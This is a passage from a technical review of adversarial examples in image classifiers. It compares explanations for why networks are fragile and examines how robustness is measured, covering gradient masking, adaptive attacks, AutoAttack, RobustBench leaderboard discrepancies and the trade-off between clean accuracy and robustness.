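Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but do not transfer to others. The attack pushes that network towards the wrong label while keeping a group of separately trained copies on the right one. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both of Ilyas and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Those trained on non-transferable ones scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their results do not rule out other causes of adversarial examples.

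Another objection is that perturbations may contain faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a random-target experiment. This leakage does not explain the fixed-rule result well, because the traces would have to outweigh much stronger visible evidence for another class. The original team wrote in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that these comments had refined their understanding.

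To estimate how common the "bugs" are, Crawford and colleagues trained four copies of a network from different random starting points and measured how far an attack on the original shifted the copies' outputs. They scaled the shift so that 1 is the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1, meaning they hardly affected the copies. At the usual budget of 8/255, only 0.2% did, so these attacks seem to work almost entirely through shared features. One weakness of the measure is that copies of one design may share a flaw that comes from the design rather than the data.

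The two kinds also respond differently to random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. After these changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while the non-transferable ones went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

They also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights shift slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the smallest change that altered shared features stayed at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. Removing bugs alone helps little, since robust accuracy at 3/255 was 7.5% with this method and 3.7% without it.

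### Whether the fault lies in the dataset

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They altered unrelated photographs until each produced the same response as an original image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A network trained in the ordinary way on these altered photographs had some robustness, and they concluded that the vulnerability comes from the dataset and not from ordinary training.

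Crawford's team repeated the experiment, and their results weaken that conclusion. At 3/255, the network trained on filtered pictures had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Their measurements suggest that the new network had still learned non-robust features from the filtered pictures.

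That would make sense if robust and non-robust features overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Filtering out these features would therefore also remove details that people recognise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them, not only the labels of one task.

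### Non-robust features in medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. The datasets contain tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). They altered only images that the first network had classified correctly, with a budget of 4/255. They started every network from random weights because pre-training would have brought in features from other data.

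They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that a common diagnosis cannot dominate the result. Networks trained on non-robust features alone scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. PneumoniaMNIST has only two classes, so a picture altered to look like the wrong class would have received the opposite label. If so, every healthy lung in the training set was labeled "pneumonia" and every diseased one "healthy", and leaked visible cues can hardly explain the 81.62% score.

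Mouton and colleagues used adversarial training, which discourages reliance on these features, to see what a network loses without them. They also tested the networks on images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and altered contrast.

| Network and test images | PathMNIST | OctMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| All features, ordinary images | 88.55% | 82.90% |
| Mainly robust features, ordinary images | 76.08% | 72.60% |
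| All features, corrupted images | 24.89% | 27.72% |
| Mainly robust features, corrupted images | 45.78% | 60.90% |

Across the five datasets, suppressing non-robust features lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 2 to 12 percentage points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points on most datasets, but not on PneumoniaMNIST. Under strong attacks at 4/255, the adversarially trained networks kept 57% to 74% balanced accuracy, while the other networks fell to practically zero.

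A hospital that expects to change scanners might accept that drawback. But the study is a weak basis for the decision, because real differences between scanners may not resemble artificial blur, and training the ordinary networks on corrupted images might have closed part of the gap. The study also used only 32-by-32-pixel images and one convolutional design. Shrinking a scan that far destroys detail a radiologist would use, which could make a network depend more on faint patterns than it would at full size.

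### Features that share the same space

The relabelling experiment shows that networks use fragile patterns, but it doesn't show why those patterns are fragile. One possible explanation is the way networks store the features they have learnt. A layer with 20 values can store 20 features as perpendicular directions. It can store 100 features by using directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. This usually works because only a few features are present in any one picture.

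The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), the strength that the next layer reads for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

Suppose 50 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. An attacker who activates each of them by only 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the reading of feature j, as much as if it were fully present. Ordinary pictures almost never activate all 50 together.

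Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small models that compress 100 features into 20 values and then reconstruct them. Such a model represents more features when each one is rarer in the data, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing how rare the features were. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip when the model arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so in these toy models superposition and vulnerability affect each other.

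To study superposition in real networks, Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18 using sparse autoencoders, which try to split a layer's values into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. Images attacked with projected gradient descent also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage of the network as clean images did. But Gorton and Lewis have no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether doing so affects robustness. The reconstruction result fits the theory of Ilyas and colleagues equally well, because a network that had dropped its non-robust features would have fewer features to store and should also be easier to reconstruct.

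Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more exact prediction. In a model that compresses its input with a matrix W and scores class j by a direction wⱼ, the best ℓ2 attack from class j to class k is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

In toy models, the perturbations found by projected gradient descent had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. When the model had as many dimensions as classes, so that superposition was unnecessary, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

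The theory also explains why attacks transfer between models. Models tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere least, so strong correlations in the data lead separately trained models to the same arrangement. Attacks transferred 5% of the time between models trained on uncorrelated features, 33% when features came in pairs, and 98% when correlations linked all of them.

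Image classifiers follow the prediction less closely. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and compared each attack's effect on the other classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but that network was only 58.7% accurate on clean images. When the layer had ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16.

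Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under light weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.79 under heavy weight decay, which squeezes the network's representation into fewer effective dimensions. Overlap between classes in the last layer therefore explains little about a CIFAR-10 network trained with light weight decay. Overlaps in earlier layers may explain more but are harder to measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

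### What gradient descent prefers

Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well, but gradient descent tends to reach only some of them, a tendency called implicit bias. It often favours networks that do well on new data, but *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proved that in certain two-layer networks it also leads to weights that leave the network vulnerable to adversarial examples, even though robust networks exist for the same data.

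Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a network learns in *Feature Averaging*. Suppose two classes together contain k kinds of picture, such as cats, dogs and horses in one class and cars, ships and lorries in the other. Their centres are perpendicular vectors of length √d in d-dimensional space. A robust network could give each kind its own unit. Gradient descent instead produces units that respond to the average of all the kinds in a class.

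An attacker can exploit the average by changing a little of everything. Subtracting 1/k of every centre in the correct class and adding 1/k of every centre in the other brings a typical picture to the boundary. The k pieces are perpendicular and each has length √d / k, so the whole change has length

√k × √d / k = √(d/k)

With d = 3,072 and k = 10, this is about 17.5. The best possible classifier could withstand changes of nearly half the distance between two centres, or about 39. The gap grows with the number of kinds.

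This explanation suggests an unusual remedy, which is to change the training labels instead of the images. Li and colleagues prove that a network trained to name each kind within a class learns the kinds separately and becomes about as robust as possible, even if its answers are later merged into two classes. They confirmed the direction of the effect on CIFAR-10 by dividing its ten classes into two groups. Networks trained on all ten labels withstood attacks better than networks trained only to tell the groups apart. Hospitals could try this where pathologists already record tumour subtypes. Finer labels would not be enough by themselves, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks train on all ten labels and still fail almost completely under attacks of size 8/255.

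Changing the network's activation function may also help. Min and Vidal (2024) show in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that, for similar clustered data, the same kind of training produces a robust network if the network uses a polynomial version of the usual activation function.

Even when gradient descent favours a boundary far from the training points, it may approach that boundary too slowly to matter. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent eventually places the boundary at 0, as far as possible from both points. But the boundary's distance from 0 after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Faster methods exist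 for linear models, but Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that the large steps these methods take could overshoot in non-linear ones.

These proofs cover only very small networks and idealized data. The theorem on averaging, for example, assumes that d is at least on the order of k¹⁰. The proofs still show that fragility can come from training even when the data and the architecture permit robustness, a possibility that the filtering experiment by Ilyas's group had seemed to rule out.

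### Everything a network would call a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from the whole set of pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold:

PM(c) = all pictures x with p(c | x) > 0.9

To sample it, they begin with a picture of random noise and change it step by step to raise the probability of class c, clipping pixel values to the valid range. They stop when the probability passes 0.9, and repeat the search up to a million times. They then measure how many directions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio:

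(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Here D is the number of values in a picture and each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. Three directions with equal variance give 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of one class gave about 10, or about 20 by a second method based on distances between neighbouring samples. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the result was more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, gave similarly high figures, even for a caption of random letters.

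Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class fills so much of the space of possible pictures that every picture lies close to every class. If so, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional classes that lie further from a random picture. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. Even in the most robust networks, classes typically had around 250 dimensions. A few of the lowest-dimensional classes in these networks, such as deer at 80 dimensions in one network, yielded samples that people can recognise, whereas samples from ordinary networks look like noise.

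This correlation cannot show that high dimension causes vulnerability, because nobody trained these networks specifically to have lower-dimensional classes, and adversarial training could produce both the robustness and the lower dimension. The link is also not close across the whole range. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had classes of 1,397 to 3,016 dimensions.

A more serious doubt is that the figure of 3,060 may largely reflect the sampling method, which starts its search from random noise. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. A tiny change to such a picture is enough to make a fragile network confident, so the samples remain almost pure noise. A robust network requires larger changes, which remove more of the noise and lower the ratio. This estimate of dimension therefore partly reflects how large a change a network withstands,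 so some correlation with robust accuracy is expected.

The comparison with people has a similar problem. It contrasts noise that an algorithm has altered with photographs, although people would also recognise a cat in a grainy photograph or a cartoon.

### Checking the toy formula

Salvatore and colleagues support their argument with a simple model, in which a class is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

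(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second term covers the other d directions and treats the ellipsoid as a sphere whose radius R is the root mean square of its semi-axes.

Their example uses D = 3,072 and semi-axes spread evenly between 6 and 30, which gives R ≈ 19.3. With 20 dimensions, the squared distance is 3,052/6, or about 509, and with 1,000 dimensions it is about 345. With all 3,072, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, but their main text gives about 50.

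The reason appears to be that the derivation in the paper's appendix replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. A stretched ellipsoid has some short axes, and a point can lie far outside it along those axes even when the point is only just outside a sphere of average radius. The squared distance to the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself is about 52, consistent with the figure in the text. The formula is accurate up to about 1,080 dimensions, beyond which it underestimates the distance. The downward trend remains after the distances are corrected.

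The model supports the theory less than the trend suggests. A squared distance of 50 is a change of length 7, while the usual limit of 8/255 allows a length of at most 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 picture, so even a full-dimensional ellipsoid would usually be out of an attacker's reach. Distance also depends on size, since a full-dimensional ball of radius 1 is at a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

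### Comparing the theories

| Explanation | Prediction | Implied remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Many small changes add up in proportion to the weights | Less linear networks |
| Tilted boundary | Penalising large weights increases robustness | Stronger regularisation |
| Too few examples | Robust accuracy keeps rising with more data after clean accuracy levels off | More data, with adversarial training |
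| High-dimensional geometry | The distance to the nearest error depends on the error rate | Fewer ordinary errors |
| Non-robust features | A network can learn real classes from perturbations alone | Training that penalises fragile patterns |
| Bugs in one network | Attacks fail on copies and after slight shifts of the picture | A smoother loss |
| Superposition | Attacks follow the overlaps between stored features | More room for each feature, or fewer features |
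| Training bias | Robust weights exist, but training misses them | Finer labels or different activation functions |
| Perceptual manifolds | Lower-dimensional classes are harder to attack | Training that shrinks the set of accepted pictures |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The data may contain fragile patterns, gradient descent may bias networks toward them, and superposition may make them easier to exploit. But some of the explanations make opposite predictions, which researchers could test with existing tools.

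One such test would vary the number of labels. Feature averaging predicts that finer labels make a network more robust, whereas superposition predicts that fitting more classes into a layer of fixed width makes it less robust. A researcher could train networks of equal width on the same pictures with 2, 10 and 100 labels, merge all their answers into the same two groups, and compare robust accuracy. Without this merging, a network with more possible answers would have more ways to be wrong.

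Tanay and Griffin recommended weight decay, which penalises large weights, to stop the decision boundary from tilting, but Stevinson and colleagues found that it increases interference. Measuring robust accuracy under strong attack as the penalty grows, while holding clean accuracy roughly constant, would show which effect is larger in a deep network.

Changing the dimension of a network's perceptual manifolds without adversarial training would settle whether high dimension causes fragility. The network could be trained to give low confidence to noise, which should sharply reduce the dimension that this sampling method finds. If attacks on photographs then succeeded as often as before, high dimension would be a symptom of fragility rather than its cause.

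The relabelling experiment could help show whether adversarial examples come mainly from the data or from the way networks are trained. Researchers could train the first network with a different activation function or training method, chosen to favour robust solutions, and then test what a second network learns from the first network's adversarial examples at the same budget. The second network should still learn the real classes if fragile patterns in the data are the main cause, but there should be few adversarial examples to learn from if the usual training is the cause.

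## Measuring robustness by attacking the model

Most experiments that could distinguish between these theories compare the robust accuracy of two networks, and nearly every claim that a defence works relies on the same kind of comparison. Researchers usually measure robust accuracy by attacking the network, a method that has repeatedly made weak defences look strong.

### What a failed attack proves

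An attack that fails may simply have missed the change that causes an error, so it gives only an upper bound:

true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy measured under any attack

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing a network's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method can do it efficiently as networks grow. Attacks give an upper bound, and a mathematical proof can give a lower bound, though usually a loose one. The two bounds almost meet for one small network on RobustBench's public leaderboard, which has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under attack. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

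Because each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, a picture should count as robust only if it survives every attack tried. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 pictures correctly, and one attack fools it on 400 of them and another on 380, including 280 that fool it under both. Together the attacks fool it on 500 pictures, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. Averaging the two results would give 61%. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

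The project's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, show the bound tightening on 50 pictures. A network from 2019 classifies 46 of the unaltered pictures correctly. Ordinary projected gradient descent leaves 29 correct, a version that adjusts its own step size leaves 27, and repeating that version with a different loss leaves 26. The network is the same throughout, but its apparent robust accuracy falls from 58% to 52%.

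### A defence that hides the slope

The bound is loosest when a defence misleads the attack, and gradient masking is the usual way this happens. One input is enough to show it. Suppose a model looks at the brightness x of a single pixel and answers "cat" whenever the score

s(x) = 10 × (x − 0.42)

is positive. A picture of a cat has x = 0.5, which scores 0.8, and the attacker may change x by up to 0.1. The slope is 10, so a gradient attack lowers x to 0.4. The score falls to −0.2 and the model misses the cat.

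A "defence" could round x to the nearest tenth before the model scores it. Every value between 0.45 and 0.55 would become 0.5, so the score would have zero slope around the cat picture. The fast gradient sign method would then have no direction to follow and would leave the picture unchanged, so the model would count as robust by this test.

Rounding has made the model easier to fool. Any x just below 0.45 rounds to 0.4 and scores −0.2, so a change slightly larger than 0.05 is enough, while the original model needed more than 0.08. An attacker who knows about the rounding can keep it when computing the score and ignore it when computing the slope. The slope is then 10 again, and the attack succeeds. This is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). An attacker could also try random changes without using slopes.

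One sign of gradient masking is that a weaker attacker succeeds more often than a stronger one. This happened with the Inception network, where adversarial images made using its own gradient caused fewer errors than images made using an undefended network.

### Nine defences, then thirteen

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The three researchers broke six of these completely and the other partly. They traced the masking to three causes, each with its own remedy:

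- Some defences contain a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. BPDA replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing gradients.
- Some change the picture or the network at random, so the gradient differs from run to run. The attacker averages it over many runs, a method called Expectation over Transformation.
- Some run a computation so long that the slopes shrink to nothing or grow without limit along the way. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid differentiating through it.

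An attack designed for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. After 2018, researchers who proposed a defence were expected to test it with an adaptive attack, and many did. But in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, even though most had come with some adaptive evaluation. The original attacks had often targeted only one component of the defence, or used a loss that was hard to optimise. Researchers also have little incentive to attack their own defence well, because breaking it would leave them without a paper to publish.

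The leaderboard still lists some defences that stronger attacks have broken. *k-Winners-Take-All*, a 2020 ICLR paper, proposes keeping only the largest values in each layer, which makes the loss jump as the image changes. One such network had 18.50% accuracy under standard attacks, but only 7.40% when a gradient-free attack was restarted 30 times. An adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of another network with the same defence to 0.16%.

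### AutoAttack and the admission rules

The 2017 survey had asked for a shared benchmark, and RobustBench is the closest thing to one. Its standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that have survived so far:

1. projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with step sizes that adjust automatically;
2. the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio;
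3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label;
4. the Square attack, which uses no gradients.

The second part exists because cross-entropy can mask gradients without anyone intending it. Suppose the network gives three classes scores of 9, 6 and 3, and the first is correct. Its probability is about 95%, so the loss has a usable slope. If a designer multiplies all the scores by 100, every answer stays the same, but the probability of a wrong class drops to about 10⁻¹³⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient disappears. The alternative loss divides one gap between scores by another:

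−(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z_largest − z_third largest)

This gives −3/6 = −0.5 before the multiplication and −300/600 = −0.5 after it.

AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so the developers of a defense cannot weaken the attack by choosing a bad step size. Croce and colleagues also run the test themselves instead of accepting submitted figures. For nearly every model they tested, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. Four entries on the CIFAR-10 list, from papers from 2019 and 2020, had clean accuracy of about 89% to 94% but robust accuracy below 1.5%.

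A fixed package of attacks cannot adapt to every defence, so RobustBench restricts which models it will test. A model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. These rules closely match the causes of masking found in 2018. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break the rules mostly make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They concede that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded types of defence.

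RobustBench meets part of the survey's request by providing public code, a fixed perturbation budget for each dataset and a library of more than 80 downloadable models. It still lacks a test that predicts resistance to future attacks. Instead, it accepts adaptive attacks from outside contributors and reports the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, which corrects errors only after someone finds a stronger attack. Its coverage is also narrow, since all the tasks are image classification.

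### Two different leaders

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) used RobustBench and named a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) also used RobustBench but listed a different network first, one that scores 73.71%.

Bunzel sorted by the AutoAttack accuracy column, while the leaderboard sorts by the column of best-known figures, which includes adaptive attacks. MeanSparse is an operation added to an already trained network. It sets internal values that are close to their average to that average, so the output is locally flat for much the same reason as in the rounding example. An attack using BPDA gets around this flatness and lowers the network's accuracy to 73.10%. The network to which MeanSparse was added is the one with 73.71%.

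The CIFAR-100 leaderboard of RobustBench has the same correction. The table gives robust accuracy for three networks with and without the addition.

| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

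Each time, an apparent gain of one or two points became a small loss. The loss may not be real, since every figure is an upper bound and a better attack might lower the original networks' figures too. But the table gives no evidence that MeanSparse makes a network more robust, and 73.71% is the better figure to quote for the state of the art.

The accuracy of another entry, which added a layer based on differential equations to a published network, fell much further. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, but adversarial images computed on the published network and transferred to the new one reduced it to 64.20%. The published network was an almost perfect surrogate, and it had gradients that the attacker could use.

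Wang also reports 76.4% for his own module, which reclassifies pictures by their distance from typical examples of each class. That figure isn't comparable with the others listed because, to save computing time, he attacked only a quarter of the test pictures, used 40 steps instead of 100 and left out FAB. The same shortened test gives 74.1% for the network listed at 73.71%. His module also breaks an assumption of the usual tests, because its answer for one picture depends partly on the others in the same batch. Wang acknowledges that the module obscures gradients, and he attacks it through two substitutes with smoother calculations. Other researchers would need to check whether those are the best substitutes.

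Robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. The adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 scores 44.04%, nearly 30 points below the leader. Bunzel notes that the newest model on any of the lists dates from 2024, so the record is two years old in 2026. Robustness may have stalled, or it may only be that fewer people are submitting models.

On ImageNet, where the budget is only 4/255, Bunzel's top model is again a MeanSparse network, with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. If an adaptive attack lowers the robust accuracy by two or three points, as in the table, the true value is below about 60%. Wang ranks a network without MeanSparse first on ImageNet, and it scored 58.3% in his shortened test.

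### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

A paper that reports 84% clean accuracy for its defended network rarely reports what the same network would have scored without the defence. Bunzel calculated this for 186 models from RobustBench. The table gives average accuracies and then the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with two kinds of undefended model.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean | Robust | Loss against best model | Loss against similar design |
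|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer estimate of how much the defence reduces accuracy. The best undefended models often have newer designs or much more training data, so part of the larger loss is unrelated to adversarial training. Even the last column is approximate, because Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design for 94 of the models. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 drops to 14.0 points, while the other three losses barely change.

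The average also includes many old models. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. Some designs reduce the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. Two of these on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have about 95.2% clean accuracy and 68% to 70% accuracy under attack.

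Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Let g be the loss of clean accuracy and r the robust accuracy gained, and assume the undefended network gets every attacked picture wrong, as the one on the leaderboard does. The defence improves overall accuracy only if the share of attacked pictures exceeds

g / (g + r)

With the ImageNet averages, this threshold is 8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%. No hospital or carmaker expects attacks on one picture in seven. But if a mistake chosen by an attacker does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.18%, or one picture in 550. The defence might well be worth using for an insurer's fraud check, but it is much harder to justify for a screening programme, where an ordinary error can also mean a missed cancer.

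### A scaling law and its ceiling

The leading CIFAR-10 network came out of an attempt to predict how far more computing power could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used adversarial training on networks with 6 to 316 million parameters, and gave them 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures. They then fitted the loss L, which mixes performance on clean and attacked pictures, to the formula

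L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while E′ stays however large both become. The formula resembles those used for language models, except that B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the pictures:

B′ = B × (1 + FID)^u and E′ = E × (1 + FID)^v

FID is a standard score for how much a set of synthetic pictures differs from real ones, and lower is better. The datasets' scores ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to 40 training runs on the best dataset, used three others to find u and v, and tested it on two held-out datasets. The formula predicted the losses on those two well, but it fitted poorly when they included the worst dataset.

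The law implied that earlier researchers had trained networks too large for their data, and that network size and the number of pictures should grow at about the same rate. Ten times the computation calls for a network roughly three times as large and roughly three times as many pictures. A network of 79 million parameters trained this way scored 71.59% under AutoAttack. The previous leader of its type scored 70.69% with the same amount of training computation and 267 million parameters. A larger run produced the 73.71%.

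Its long-range forecast is discouraging, because even with perfect pictures and unlimited N and D, the loss settles near E, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Approaching that accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The 73.71% network used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates to almost a billion times as much computation as the data cover.

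That distance is a good reason to doubt the exact ceiling. A slight error in the fitted exponents would barely affect predictions within the range of the experiments but would change them greatly at 10³⁰. A second formula, which treats picture quality differently, gives a similar E (0.52 instead of 0.48), but it uses many of the same runs. The law also covers only one family of networks and one training method. The conclusion that scaling up this approach is impractical is well supported. The paper's claim that perfect robustness is impossible needs another argument, which Bartoldson and colleagues base on the test pictures.

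### Pictures that people get wrong too

AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. GPT-4 and three members of the research team tried to classify the altered images, and the three people later classified the originals. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set was 90.46%, close to the ceiling the scaling law had predicted.

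The attack accounts for only about 6.6 percentage points of that 10% error. The human readers were about 25 points more accurate on the clean versions of the 2,629 pictures, which suggests that they would have misread roughly 300 of them without the attack. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and a bird at that size can be hard to tell from an aeroplane.

A separate count by Bartoldson and colleagues gave a similar number. They called an altered picture valid if at least two of the four readers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures, about 7% of the test set, no longer fitted their label. In 39% of these, most readers made the same mistake as the network, and some show a clear picture of the wrong animal. The rest show nothing recognisable.

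These pictures fail the third condition in the definition of an adversarial example, that the correct label must stay the same. Counting them as errors penalises a network for choosing the same label as people do. Without them, the leading model's robust accuracy is 79.49% and human accuracy rises to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of about 17 percentage points.

The problem is probably worse for strong networks than for weak ones. Changes nobody can see are enough to fool an ordinary network, but an attack on a robust one has to add something that looks like another class. An 8/255 budget that seemed safely small in 2017 therefore becomes less safe as networks improve. The 2017 survey proposed having a crowd of people check the images, which would deal with this, but three members of the research team are far fewer people than that. Nobody has done an equivalent check of medical images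 on this scale, which would require radiologists.

### Attacks outside the training budget

All the leaderboard figures so far measure robustness to the kind of change the network was trained on. An attacker can choose another kind, and simple geometry shows how much freedom that gives them.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Robustness to every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 guarantees robustness to ℓ2 changes only up to length 8/255, or 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one value. The ℓ2 leaderboard uses 0.5, about 16 times as large. Conversely, robustness to all ℓ2 changes of length 0.5 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. Networks are usually more robust than these guarantees imply, but training does not ensure this.

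Patches fall even further outside the ℓ∞ budget. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels changes only 75 of the 3,072 values, but it can change each by the full range, about 32 times the budget. A high place on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand stickers on road signs, and it doesn't show how a vehicle would react to a wrong label.

An undefended network can be more accurate than adversarially trained ones under natural changes to the image. In the project instructions that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 74.4% of pictures correctly in the heaviest simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks classify 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average over all the simulated corruptions, but a carmaker would also want to know the accuracy in fog.

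To measure resistance to several kinds of attack, an evaluator has to run all of them on the same images and count only the images that the network classifies correctly under every attack. Separate scores are not enough. If a network scores 70% against ℓ∞ changes, 65% against ℓ2 changes and 60% against patches, its accuracy against an attacker who can choose among them could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. RobustBench reports each norm on a separate leaderboard, so its figures don't determine a network's accuracy against an attacker who can choose the norm.

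### Randomised and purifying defences

The leaderboard's admission rules exclude two popular families of defence. Randomised defences add noise to the picture or vary the network on each run. Purification passes the picture through a generative model that tries to restore a clean version. Older purifiers use optimisation to search for the closest picture that the generator can produce. Newer ones add random noise and remove it in many small steps.

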